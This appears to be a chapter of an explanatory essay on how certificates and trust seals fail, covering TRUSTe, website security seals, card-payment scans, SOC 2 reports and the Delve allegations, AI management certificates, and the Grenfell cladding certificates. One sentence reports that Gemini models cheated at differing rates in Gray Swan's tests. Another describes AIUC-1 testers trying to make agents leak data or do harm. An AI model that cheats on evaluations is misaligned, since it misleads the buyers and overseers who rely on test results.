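The certifier has little short-run reason to prevent this, because it earns fees only from the sites it approves. Companies that need a SOC 2 report likewise pay their own auditor. Edelman suggests that a bad seal can survive and keep attracting paying sites if some visitors are naive or learn slowly, because those visitors go on trusting the reputation that its first, reputable members created.

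### Edelman's comparison

Edelman posted the first version of his study in 2006. He took about 529,000 popular websites from a list supplied by a large US internet provider and checked which held a seal. He judged the sites' behavior by ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also used a virtual computer to install the programs each site offered and scan for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

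| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnline privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained after Edelman adjusted for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org.

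A more serious objection is that sites with many features have more ways to fail an automated test and may also be more likely to buy a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites with downloads or email sign-up forms. The association between seals and failed tests was about half as strong as in the raw comparison but still statistically significant, so the kinds of site that bought seals probably explain some, but not all, of the original gap.

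BBBOnline, run by the Better Business Bureau, had stricter rules. Applicants had to belong to a local branch of the Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the average rate, but that difference could be due to chance. Edelman writes that the good result also held among sites with downloads or forms, but the figure in his table shows the opposite, and it isn't statistically significant either. The evidence that BBBOnline did better than TRUSTe is stronger, since about 16 of its sites would have been untrustworthy at TRUSTe's rate.

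BBBOnline's stricter checks were slow, however. It had a backlog of applications, reported only 631 certificates in total and later closed the programme to new applicants.

Edelman also used old membership lists to test whether TRUSTe's seal had deteriorated. Of the 1,467 members in January 2000, 1.8% were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. This is consistent with the seal keeping its early reputation while its members became less trustworthy. But Edelman had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. Some untrustworthy sites from 2000 may have closed before SiteAdvisor could rate them, which would make the early lists look better than they were.

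### What a visitor should have inferred

The odds that a site was bad were 50 to 874 with TRUSTe's seal and 13,148 to 515,309 without it. The odds were therefore about 2.2 times as high with the seal (95% confidence interval roughly 1.7 to 3.0). A visitor could multiply their own odds by this ratio, so someone who would put the risk at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) for an unfamiliar site without a seal should have put it at about 20% for a similar site with one.

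This is a rough guide, because the multiplier is smaller among sites with downloads or forms and hardly matters for a site the visitor already knows well. The multiplier reflects which sites chose to buy a seal, since the seal itself didn't make any site worse.

Almost 95% of the sealed sites were still trustworthy, so visitors who relied on the seal would usually have had a good experience and little chance to discover that unsealed sites were safer on average.

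### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) answered that its process was rigorous. On average, 12% of applicants did not earn certification, and every successful applicant had to change its policies, practices or website first. These figures are consistent with Edelman's. Suppose 100 sites apply and TRUSTe rejects 12, all of them bad. If 5.4% of the remaining 88 are bad too, about 17 of the original 100 were bad, and TRUSTe stopped roughly seven in ten of them. Even a fairly effective filter can produce a misleading seal if bad sites are much more likely to apply. TRUSTe probably stopped a smaller share than this, since some rejected sites may have been honest but failed to finish the paperwork.

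TRUSTe also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy, which is a fair point about what the seal covered. Maxmoolah, a member that offered free gifts, had a privacy policy that allowed it to share users' email addresses, and a test address received 485 emails in a week. The site may have been doing what its policy disclosed. But few people who saw a seal from a company called TRUSTe would have expected that, and Edelman's measure was closer to what visitors cared about. TRUSTe added that, as an accreditation programme, it "will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy", which is a poor policy for a mark meant to help visitors avoid bad sites.

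The Gratis Internet case is a clearer failure because TRUSTe's rules covered the company's conduct. After complaints, TRUSTe investigated Gratis in 2004 and cleared it. Gratis was later found to have sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its own privacy policy. TRUSTe pointed out that it had publicly expelled Gratis before New York's attorney general sued, and cited this as proof that complaints led to sanctions.

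Edelman had named four dubious members of TRUSTe's programme. TRUSTe replied that Maxmoolah and Direct Revenue, which made advertising software, had left. Edelman responded in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that they had held seals for at least 13 and eight months respectively. Webhancer, which made tracking software, kept its seal while it waited for a new software review.

TRUSTe said the fourth, FunWebProducts, had never been certified and was on its public member list because of a database error. Edelman found six similar sites on the list, so the mistake could have inflated his count. If all seven were among his 50 untrustworthy sites and none belonged on the list, the share of certified sites that were untrustworthy would fall from 5.4% to 4.7%, still nearly double the rate for other sites. The error could also have misled visitors who checked TRUSTe's list.

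### The FTC's case over missing reviews

TRUSTe told the public that it recertified every member each year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had failed to do so in more than 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe also became a for-profit company in 2008 but kept recertifying some clients whose privacy policies still described it as a non-profit. That description could have mattered to a visitor judging whether TRUSTe was impartial.

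The FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe in November 2014, saying that "Seals and certifications are persuasive to consumers", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The FTC's final order (2015) prohibited TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process or corporate status. TRUSTe also paid $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review.

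The case shows only that TRUSTe had not checked the unreviewed sites, not that they had broken its rules. *Privacy Certification Program Settles COPPA Violations with NYAG* describes a later case in which New York's attorney general accused TRUSTe of failing to scan certified children's sites for prohibited tracking. In some instances, TRUSTe had accepted members' assurances that the tracking was legal.

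### Seals for security and card payments

A security seal usually means that a company has scanned a website for weaknesses hackers could exploit, which is a narrower claim than TRUSTe's. *Clubbing Seals* (Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, 2014) studied ten companies that sold these seals and found 8,302 websites displaying them. The researchers matched 2,238 of these sites with unsealed sites of the same type and similar popularity, then compared the two groups on nine measures of common protections. Three measures differed significantly, and two of those favoured the unsealed sites. The study found no clear sign of adverse selection, in which less secure sites are more likely to buy seals, but the seals didn't identify better-protected sites either.

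To test the scans, the researchers built an online shop with 12 planted weaknesses and bought or trialled seals from eight of the companies. The best scan found five of the 11 weaknesses within its scope, and two scans found none. The researchers also asked 1,000 sealed sites for permission to attack them. Nine agreed, and the researchers found severe weaknesses in seven of them after a day's work on each. Not all of the weaknesses were subtle. One certified shop returned a database error when the researchers sent it a message, because of the apostrophe in "don't". Nine volunteers can't represent thousands of sites, however.

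When a site failed a scan and didn't fix the problem in time, most of the seal companies made the seal invisible. Visitors couldn't tell a site that had failed from one that had never bought a seal, so a failing site lost only the reassurance that the seal had given them.

Unlike privacy seals, certification for card payments is compulsory. Banks require online shops to comply with the card industry's security standard, and most small shops do so by completing a questionnaire and passing a scan every three months. Because all these shops must take part, dishonest ones can't be overrepresented merely because they are keener to apply. But each shop still chooses and pays its scanning company, so it can look for a lenient one.

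*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) tested six scanning services on a shop with 29 remotely detectable weaknesses. Shops had to fix 26 of them to comply with the card industry's security standard. The researchers fixed only what each service demanded, then requested a new scan.

| Service | Price | On the industry's approved list? | Weaknesses found | Repairs demanded |
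|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 10 |
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 21 |
| Scanner 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 10 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 13 |
| Scanner 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 9 |
| Scanner 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 3 |

All six certified the shop while it still had serious weaknesses, including a login page that sent passwords without encryption. Five did so despite finding problems that should have led to automatic failure. Price was a poor guide to quality, since Scanner 4 used Scanner 1's technology and got the same results for a sixth of the price.

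Rahaman and colleagues then ran a gentler scan on 1,203 real websites that accepted cards and found that 86% had at least one weakness that the standard required them to fix. However, the researchers assumed that the sites had passed a certification scan, because banks require one, but did not confirm it. The most common problem, on 63% of sites, was a missing check on code loaded from other websites, which only one of the six services had reported in the test shop. Fewer sites had more obviously dangerous faults, with 14% handling sensitive information without encryption and 5% exposing a database port to the internet.

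Passing an assessment has not prevented large thefts. Criminals stole the details of 40 million cards from the retailer Target in 2013, after it had been marked compliant.

### How shoppers respond

Despite these weaknesses, seals do seem to increase sales. In *The value of third-party assurance seals in online retailing*, Özpolat, Gao and Jank (2013) analysed 9,098 visits to an online shop that displayed a seal during some visits, chosen at random. Visitors who saw the seal were more likely to buy. This is stronger evidence than the questionnaires used in most experiments on AI labels, because it measures actual purchases. However, a large seal provider ran the experiment and had an interest in the result.

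Özpolat and Jank found in *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals* that seals worked better for small retailers and new customers. This supports the assumption that sellers with little reputation gain more from a seal, although an unknown shop isn't necessarily a bad one. More than two seals could make shoppers less likely to complete a purchase.

Laboratory results are less consistent. *Seals on Retail Web Sites* (Kimery and McCord, 2008) found that people were poor at noticing and remembering well-known seals, including TRUSTe's. Of the 16 earlier studies reviewed in *Why so skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024), six found a positive effect on trust or perceived protection, seven found an effect only under some conditions, and three found none. A seal could still raise a shop's sales by persuading a few hesitant customers, even if the rest ignored it.

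Lins and colleagues also tested what happens when people learn that a certifier is lax. They showed 757 US participants the website of an invented cloud storage service with an invented "Trusted Cloud" seal. Four groups then read different versions of a magazine article about the seal, while a control group read no article. The versions described the assessment as either thorough or an unsupervised self-assessment, and the certifier as either reputable or doubtful. In the doubtful version, the certifier had been ordered to pay $200,000 for skipping reviews, much like TRUSTe.

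Participants who read that both the assessment and the certifier were sound were less sceptical than any of the other three groups. Criticism of either one was enough to raise doubts about both. Which article participants read accounted for about 9% of the variation in disbelief in the seal and 7% in mistrust of the certifier. More sceptical participants also felt less protected by the storage service and trusted it less.

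Lins and colleagues conclude that a doubtful seal can backfire on the company that displays it, but every participant saw the seal, so the experiment can't show whether the service would have fared better without one. The results fit the delegation account, in which people trust a mark less when they learn that the certifier does poor work. But the researchers didn't measure whether sceptical participants checked the service themselves, and ordinary shoppers rarely see an article about the certifier beside the seal.

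Few people seem to check whether a trust mark is genuine. In Amtivo's *Britain's £5 Billion Trust Problem* (2026), a survey of 1,560 UK adults, 55% said they had never done so and another 17% said they wouldn't know how. Almost a third claimed to recognise at least one of three marks that Amtivo had invented. Many of these false recognitions were weak, since only 17% of respondents claimed to know what an invented mark meant. Amtivo sells certification and uses the report to recommend accredited certifiers, so it benefits if people worry about fake marks.

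A visitor who clicked on TRUSTe's seal reached a page on TRUSTe's website that confirmed the member's name, the seals it held and their dates. The page could confirm that TRUSTe had issued the seal even when TRUSTe had skipped the annual review, so checking that the seal was genuine would not have revealed the missing review.

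## SOC 2 reports, AI certificates and the Delve allegations

Companies that buy software ask for a SOC 2 report and rarely look for a seal like TRUSTe's. The vendor chooses and pays the accountant who signs the report, much as websites paid TRUSTe, but the report gives a buyer far more to examine than a logo does. In March 2026 an anonymous investigation accused Delve, a start-up that helped hundreds of companies obtain these reports, of mass-producing them. The affair provides some evidence of how buyers use these reports and whether they would notice a worthless one.

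### How a security review proceeds

After a vendor returns the buyer's questionnaire with its SOC 2 report, the security reviewer compares the two and asks for proof, such as the latest penetration test, of anything that seems doubtful or especially important. The reviewer then approves the vendor, sets conditions or rejects it.

A vendor's questionnaire answers can match its report even when both are false. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) reports that Delve's software filled in about 70% of a typical buyer's questionnaire, using template policies that the vendor had adopted without changes. DeepDelver is the pen name of an anonymous employee of one of these vendors, who investigated Delve with users at other customers. Some answers claimed a 200-hour penetration test that nobody had carried out. A reviewer who compared the answers with the vendor's policies would have found a perfect match,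 and only a request for the test report would have exposed the false claim.

### What a SOC 2 report contains

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for SOC 2 reports. Before SOC 2 reports existed, software vendors showed buyers an accountant's report called SAS 70, which let vendors choose which controls to include, according to Zeltser. Vendors still have a lot of choice with SOC 2. A report can cover one to five subjects: security, availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. The vendor also describes the system that the accountant will examine and lists the controls.

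A Type I report assesses whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year. For example, a Type I report might confirm that a company has a procedure for closing the accounts of employees who leave. For a Type II report, the accountant would pick several people who left during the period and check when their accounts were closed.

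| Part of the report | Who is responsible for it | What a careful reader looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's opinion | The accountant | Who signed it, and any reservations |
| Management's assertion | The vendor | The dates and subjects covered |
| System description | The vendor | Whether it includes the product on sale, which suppliers it excludes, and which controls it leaves to the customer |
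| Controls, tests and results | The vendor lists the controls; the accountant designs the tests and writes the results | Exceptions, meaning controls that failed a test, and weak tests |
| Other information | The vendor | Explanations that the accountant has not audited |

Customers can easily overlook the controls left to them because these appear in a document about the vendor's security. Multi-factor authentication was one such control for Snowflake's customers.

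KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) advises readers to look closely at how the auditor tested each control. If the auditor mainly asked the vendor's staff whether a control worked, the result is little better than a questionnaire. A single example can also mislead, because one security alert shows that the vendor's monitoring software produces alerts, but not that anyone dealt with them throughout the period the report covers.

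A report with some exceptions can be more reassuring than a spotless one, because most organisations make some mistakes. AAFCPAs (2026), an accounting firm, gave this advice two days before the Delve investigation appeared. Both firms have a commercial interest in persuading buyers that careful audits are worth paying for, but buyers can apply these checks without hiring either.

In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, stresses that SOC 2 is not a certification. A badge would imply that all companies with a report had met the same requirements, but one report may cover all five subjects and another only security. Vendors still commonly advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified", which hides the subjects their report covered, the information a buyer most needs.

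### Certificates for AI

None of the five SOC 2 subjects deals specifically with whether an AI model is biased or invents facts. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is about AI, but its requirements cover how an organisation manages AI. The organisation has to assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, audit its own work and correct problems. An outside certifier checks that it does so, within a scope that the organisation defines.

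The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate or a minimum resistance to prompt injection. A company could follow it faithfully, find that its model gives wrong answers 10% of the time, record the risk and accept it. A company can also produce very different models under one management system. Google made both of the Gemini models whose cheating rates differed widely in Gray Swan's tests, and a buyer couldn't have used a certificate for the company's management to tell which model cheated more. The certificate is better evidence that someone at the vendor is responsible for handling a complaint about the model.

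AIUC-1 assesses the product more directly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents, launched the standard in 2025. It combines a review of the vendor's policies with repeated technical tests, in which testers try to make an agent leak data or do something harmful. The results are useful to a buyer if the agent on sale uses the same model, tools and permissions as the one tested.

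The link to insurance could also make the certifier stricter. TRUSTe lost nothing directly when a certified site misused people's data, whereas an insurer that certifies a bad agent may have to pay for the damage. That incentive is weak if the policy excludes the most likely failures or if the company that awards the certificate passes the risk to another insurer. A buyer therefore needs to know what the policy covers and who pays.

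### What the investigation alleged

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023. It went through Y Combinator, a well-known start-up investor, and later raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation. Delve promised that its AI would prepare companies for a SOC 2 audit in days instead of months.

Delve first quoted DeepDelver's employer $15,000. When the employer threatened to go elsewhere, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration testers, it would have paid them only $30 an hour. DeepDelver writes that there were many red flags but that the employer wanted to finish quickly.

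In late December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed hundreds of Delve's customers, saying that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports had been open to the public and that the reports were fraudulent. DeepDelver's group analysed the leaked files, which included 494 SOC 2 reports. The group found that 493 of the reports contained the same awkward sentence about security software, and 492 shared a grammatical mistake.

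The search counted shared sentences and did not measure how much of each report was the same, so news coverage that calls 493 reports "nearly identical" slightly overstates the finding. Some of the leaked documents were tests filled in with random letters such as "sdf", so the 494 reports do not represent 494 companies.

The 259 Type II reports are stronger evidence. According to every one, the auditor could not test four controls because the company had not suffered a security incident, made an important staff change or lost a customer. If each company independently had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers during the audit period, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 1 in 590,000.

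DeepDelver also found drafts in which the auditor's favourable conclusions were complete before the customer had described its own company. This is more serious than shared wording, because a template can legitimately save time when companies use similar controls, but an auditor can't judge evidence it doesn't yet have.

According to DeepDelver, over 99% of Delve's recent customers had used one of two closely connected audit firms. An auditor in that position risks losing most of its work if it rejects what the software company sends. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026), which explains the AICPA's ethics rules without naming Delve, warns accountants about this kind of dependence and about software companies that set the audit's fee or deadline.

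### Delve's reply and what followed

After the December email, Kaushik wrote to customers that the email's claims were false and that their reports remained valid. He said that human error had exposed a document with links to drafts. When the full investigation appeared in March, Delve replied that it did not conduct audits and that only independent, licensed auditors issued the final reports, according to TechInformed. Customers could use their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates.

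The point about who issues the reports does not answer the main allegation, because an independent firm could have signed conclusions that Delve wrote. Delve's better argument is that the leaked documents were drafts, which auditors might have changed after testing the evidence. DeepDelver replies that the final reports had the same wording as the drafts, with a digital signature added, and gives two customers as examples. The auditors' working papers would settle this by showing whether anyone had tested the controls.

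On April 3, Kaushik and Kocalar released a video blaming "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. They accused DeepDelver of fabricating claims and taking data out of context. How DeepDelver got the files could matter in court, but it has little bearing on whether they are genuine. Kaushik had already acknowledged that the spreadsheet was Delve's.

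Y Combinator removed Delve from its programme at about the same time, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". This doesn't establish that Y Combinator believed the allegations about audits, because DeepDelver had also just accused Delve of copying open-source code from another Y Combinator company, according to weMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. weMoral, which sells whistleblowing software, also reports that a class action naming Delve began in a federal court in California on April 21.

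Several of Delve's best-known customers, including the AI companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced they were moving to competitors. Delve offered customers free new audits and penetration tests. None of these events was an official finding that the reports were false. In late May, Chio still described the allegations as unproven in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026).

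### What the buyers did with the reports

DeepDelver's employer used its Delve report to sell to large companies. "Quite a few" of them ticked a box, apparently without opening the report. Others asked the employer to prove its claims and wanted to see the penetration test, which did not exist, and the latest risk assessment, which was a Delve template. The employer tried to do the missing work in time, but could not keep up with the questions and lost several deals.

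DeepDelver's account is fairly credible because it makes an embarrassing admission, that the company knew some of its answers were false and kept quiet. But the account comes from one anonymous vendor and has no numbers, and a vendor can't see what happens inside a customer's security team. A buyer who asked nothing may have read the report and found it convincing, or may have decided that the product was too unimportant for more questions.

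Chio writes that some large technology companies "appear to have accepted" Delve's documents. He runs a company that sells software for assessing vendors, so he benefits when buyers doubt the documents they already have. Delve's founders told DeepDelver's employer that practically every Fortune 500 company accepted Delve's reports without question, but they were trying to keep a customer.

There is no good evidence that any buyer noticed the copied text before the leak. The buyers who held up deals did so because they wanted documents the vendor could not produce. According to weMoral, one security chief later said that Delve's low price had bothered him for months, but it isn't clear whether he acted on this.

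Auditors had noticed something similar. In *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in the Journal of Accountancy in February 2026, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman complained about cheap reports from providers he did not name. He said that anyone who compared five of these reports would find that "they're all exactly the same". Schellman competes with such providers, but his complaint was specific enough for readers to check.

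A buyer would have had trouble making that comparison. If 1% of vendors used Delve, a company with 50 vendors would have had a 9% chance of holding two or more Delve reports, and a company with 200 vendors would have had a 60% chance. Even then, different analysts might have read the reports months apart. Other signs were visible in a single report.

| Sign, according to DeepDelver | What a buyer needed to spot it |
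|---|---|
| The vendor's assertion covered all five subjects, but the tests covered only security | One report |
| The test result for cyber-insurance discussed security incidents instead of insurance | One report |
| The same word was missing from the same sentence in every Type II report | Two reports |
| Questionnaire answers described a penetration test that never happened | A request for the test report |
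| The auditor's conclusions existed before the customer had described its company | The unfinished drafts, which buyers don't normally see |

The first sign was the most important because it showed that the vendor had claimed more than the auditor examined. Buyers could find it just by comparing two parts of the report. Those who didn't raise it either hadn't read both parts or didn't think the difference was worth raising.

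This is some of the best evidence on displaced scrutiny in a real purchasing process, but it doesn't show that the reports made buyers feel safe. A reviewer who ticks a box without opening the report may only need it for the file, as the cover account predicts. We also don't know whether that reviewer would have done anything more without a report.

Chio reports that security teams responded to the scandal by demanding independent verification from vendors that had used Delve. This response also doesn't show whether reviewers had relied on the reports to delegate work sensibly or to protect themselves from blame. Reviewers who were delegating would want verification once they learned that the auditor might be unreliable, and those avoiding blame would want it because a Delve report no longer protected them.

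The clearest account of a skipped check concerns a Delve customer, DeepDelver's employer. The company doubted that an auditor would accept Delve's ready-made board minutes and risk assessments, but Delve repeatedly named Lovable and other successful customers until "we just took their word for it and moved on". Other buyers' names, rather than a certificate, reassured the company. DeepDelver had a reason to describe the company as misled, because the company had knowingly adopted minutes of a meeting that never took place.

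### LiteLLM's certificates

LiteLLM lets developers send requests to more than 100 AI models through one interface. Its website advertised SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certification. Apostol's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* reports that Delve had handled the earlier certification work, as does TechInformed, citing TechCrunch.

On March 24, 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM's free software package that were designed to steal passwords and cloud credentials. These versions were available for about 40 minutes. A week later, developers were downloading LiteLLM nearly 3.5 million times a day. At that rate, they would download it about 97,000 times in 40 minutes, though many of those downloads would be of older, safe versions.

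The attackers got in through Trivy, an already compromised security scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its software. LiteLLM said it made the damage worse by keeping long-lasting release credentials where the scanner could reach them, sharing one environment between tasks, and not specifying which version of Trivy to use.

A thorough auditor might have questioned these practices, since the SOC 2 criteria cover system access and supplier management. But audits rely on samples and often miss things, so the breach doesn't prove that LiteLLM's reports were false. LiteLLM said the attack did not affect its hosted cloud service. If a SOC 2 report covered only that service, buyers could have learned nothing from it about the free package, even if the audit had been excellent.

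Many developers who install a free package never ask for a report. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor, which supplies AI companies with training data, confirmed a breach through LiteLLM. At least one lawsuit over that breach also names Delve and LiteLLM's maker, BerriAI, according to CorrMag. It is unclear whether anyone at Mercor had looked at LiteLLM's certificates. If nobody had, the certificates can't have led Mercor to skip a check of its own.

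LiteLLM announced on March 30 that it would seek new certification with the help of independent auditors and Vanta, one of Delve's competitors. LiteLLM made this decision within a week of the breach and during the publicity about Delve, so the decision doesn't show which of the two worried its customers more.

### What shared audits save

Defenders of delegation argue that one good audit can spare a thousand customers from each inspecting the same vendor. The idea is well established in financial auditing, where auditors use a related report, SOC 1, to reduce their own testing of a client's suppliers (Forvis Mazars, 2026).

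Shared audits also help small vendors. A start-up with ten employees can't host an inspection for every customer, so without them large companies might buy only from vendors they already knew. Software that automates evidence collection lowers the cost further. KPMG and the AICPA both support such tools, as long as an accountant still interprets the evidence. Pawlicki adds that most companies hire credible auditors and that coverage of alleged fraud makes this easy to forget.

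One bad audit misleads every customer who relies on it, but no single customer has much reason to investigate. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an audit is empty, that relying on an empty audit costs each buyer $50,000 on average, and that investigating costs $5,000. Investigating would save a buyer only $1,000 on average, which is less than it costs. But if 1,000 buyers rely on the report, one shared investigation would save them $1 million on average. The AICPA could therefore protect buyers more efficiently by checking the auditors than buyers could by each rereading the reports.

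That oversight has been slow. Other accountants review firms in the AICPA's programme once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A firm could sign thousands of template reports between two reviews. Under instructions from May 2026, described in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), examining a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm's deadlines look unrealistic, reviewers should compare several reports, often about five. Identical risk assessments and tests count as a failure to meet professional standards.

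O'Brien suggested this comparison, but few buyers could have made it. It should catch copying as extensive as DeepDelver alleges, because almost any two of the leaked reports would have been enough to reveal it. It would be less effective against a firm that varied its wording but still tested nothing.

Regulation doesn't guarantee good audits either. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver cites BF Borgers, an accounting firm whose work on public companies was open to federal inspection. The Securities and Exchange Commission eventually charged it with fabricating audit documents that supported more than 1,500 filings. Oliver argues that oversight of SOC 2 reports on private companies is even less clear because it is divided between the AICPA and state boards.

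### What regulators and professional bodies tell buyers

Financial regulators allow companies to use these reports but expect them to read what they collect. In their 2023 guidance, US bank regulators tell banks to consider whether the scope and results of a SOC report or certificate are relevant to the service they are buying, and whether they suggest more scrutiny is needed. Banks may also share the work of investigating a supplier. If a bank can't get the information it wants, it should record the gap and decide whether it can manage the risk another way. That would address the problem with the AI FactSheets, where a buyer could file a certificate without getting an answer to its original question.

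New York's Department of Financial Services gave similar advice in October 2025 to the banks, insurers and other firms it supervises. The firms can't hand responsibility for cybersecurity compliance to a supplier. An outside audit is one of many things to consider, along with the supplier's access controls, its encryption and the suppliers it relies on. The department also suggests contract terms on whether a supplier may use the firm's data to train AI, a subject that a SOC 2 report may not cover.

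The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides responsibility for AI security controls among model providers, application developers and customers. A vendor's certificate can't show that a customer has put its own controls in place, such as limits on which records an AI agent may open.

Lawyers have pointed out that firms can be liable for relying on a bad report. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises people who manage US employee benefit plans that their legal duties still apply and that they must interpret SOC 2 reports, not just collect them. A report therefore offers less protection from blame, at least to a reviewer who never opened it.

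*Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, recommends asking whether the auditor designed the tests and whether the auditor has a business relationship with the vendor's compliance software company. It also advises companies to choose five to ten of their own published controls at random and confirm that the evidence for them exists.

Buyers could use that method. DeepDelver says more than half of the security measures on the company's Delve web page were not in place. If half of a vendor's claims are false, asking for proof of five chosen at random has a 97% chance of exposing at least one false claim. If only a tenth are false, the chance is 41%, and asking for proof of ten raises it to 65%. The requests take little of the buyer's time, and an honest vendor should already have the evidence from its audit.

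## Fire-safety certificates for the cladding on Grenfell Tower

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London on 14 June 2017 killed 72 people and was the UK's worst residential fire since the Second World War, according to Specification Online's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry publishes damning Phase 2 report* (2024). A public inquiry questioned many of the people who made, certified, sold and approved the building's cladding and obtained their emails, whereas Delve's customers have not had to explain under oath how they used its reports.

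A refurbishment completed in 2016 had covered the tower in insulation and aluminium panels. The panels, Arconic's Reynobond 55 PE, had a layer of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two thin sheets of aluminium. They were the main reason the fire spread so quickly. The insulation behind them was also combustible. Most of it was Celotex RS5000, and about 5% was Kingspan K15.

All three products had certificates. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial body that assesses building products, had certified the panels and K15. Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents councils' building inspectors, had certified both types of insulation.

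### One panel with two fire ratings

Builders could rivet flat Reynobond panels to a frame or, as on Grenfell Tower, hang panels on rails after a fabricator had folded them into trays called cassettes.

In December 2004, a French laboratory tested both forms for Arconic. The riveted panel earned a B on the European scale, which runs from A1 (best) to F. The laboratory stopped the cassette test after about 14 minutes because the panel was giving off too much heat. *The testing and marketing of key products* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024), part of the inquiry's final report, explains that making a cassette exposes more of the plastic, and that the tray can trap the plastic as it melts. Even the riveted panel's B was doubtful, because Claude Wehrle, who handled Arconic's technical dealings with the BBA, later told colleagues that the company had got it by "arranging" the test.

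Arconic needed a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA) to sell the panels for British housing, and its contract with the BBA required it to disclose its test data. When the BBA asked for fire results in 2007, Arconic's Claude Wehrle sent only the result for the riveted version. Arconic kept testing the panels after the BBA had certified them.

| Period | Riveted panel | Cassette | What Arconic told the BBA |
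|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | B | Test stopped, no rating | The riveted result only |
| 2010–2011 | B | E | Nothing |
| 2013 to early 2014 | C in the test, but Arconic chose an E rating | E | Nothing |
| December 2014 | C | E | Nothing |

In 2010 Wehrle wrote to colleagues that the cassette's failure to reach class B for fire performance had to stay "VERY CONFIDENTIAL". He later declined to testify to the inquiry in person, citing a French law on giving evidence abroad. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 24* reports that Arconic's president, Claude Schmidt, accepted that the company had told the BBA a misleading half-truth, but said "deliberate" was too strong a word for the concealment. The inquiry concluded that Arconic had acted deliberately and dishonestly.

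### What a careful reader could have found

The BBA wrote on the front page of the certificate, issued in January 2008, that the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface". Class 0 was a British fire rating for surfaces, and government guidance accepted either Class 0 or a European B rating for the outside of buildings over 18 metres. The certificate showed both riveted panels and cassettes, with no indication that they behaved differently in a fire.

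Arconic had given the BBA no evidence that the panel with the ordinary plastic core met Class 0. The British test results it supplied were for a version with a fire-retardant core. John Albon of the BBA told the inquiry that the certificate's phrase "may be regarded" did not mean the panels had achieved Class 0, and that anyone who read the whole certificate would have understood this. He conceded that the wording was "poor".

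Albon had a point, because the certificate said further on that the British tests used "a fire retardant sample" and that other colours might not perform as well. The BBA meant the certificate to cover only three finishes, which did not include either of the colours chosen for Grenfell. The inquiry agreed that a competent professional should have read the certificate in full. But even a careful reader could not have learned from it that the cassette had failed its test.

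The BBA also missed the statement in the laboratory's report that the B rating applied only to the riveted form, and it accepted the rating for the product in general. Nobody on its staff was an expert in how materials react to fire.

A review that began in 2013 was another chance to correct the certificate. The BBA wrote to Arconic at least twelve times without getting the information it needed. At the time, it did not suspend certificates when manufacturers failed to answer, and in January 2015 it completed the review using public material such as Arconic's website and brochures. As with TRUSTe's skipped reviews, the certificate looked current although nobody had properly checked it. Arconic confirmed the order for Grenfell's panels less than two months after the review was completed.

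### How one certificate led to another

Government guidance gave builders two main options for insulating buildings over 18 metres. They could use a material that met the technical definition of "limited combustibility", or show that the complete wall had passed a full-scale fire test. K15 did not meet the definition. One wall containing it passed the test in 2005, but the result applied only to that exact wall, which had a masonry backing and outer boards that nobody would use on a real building.

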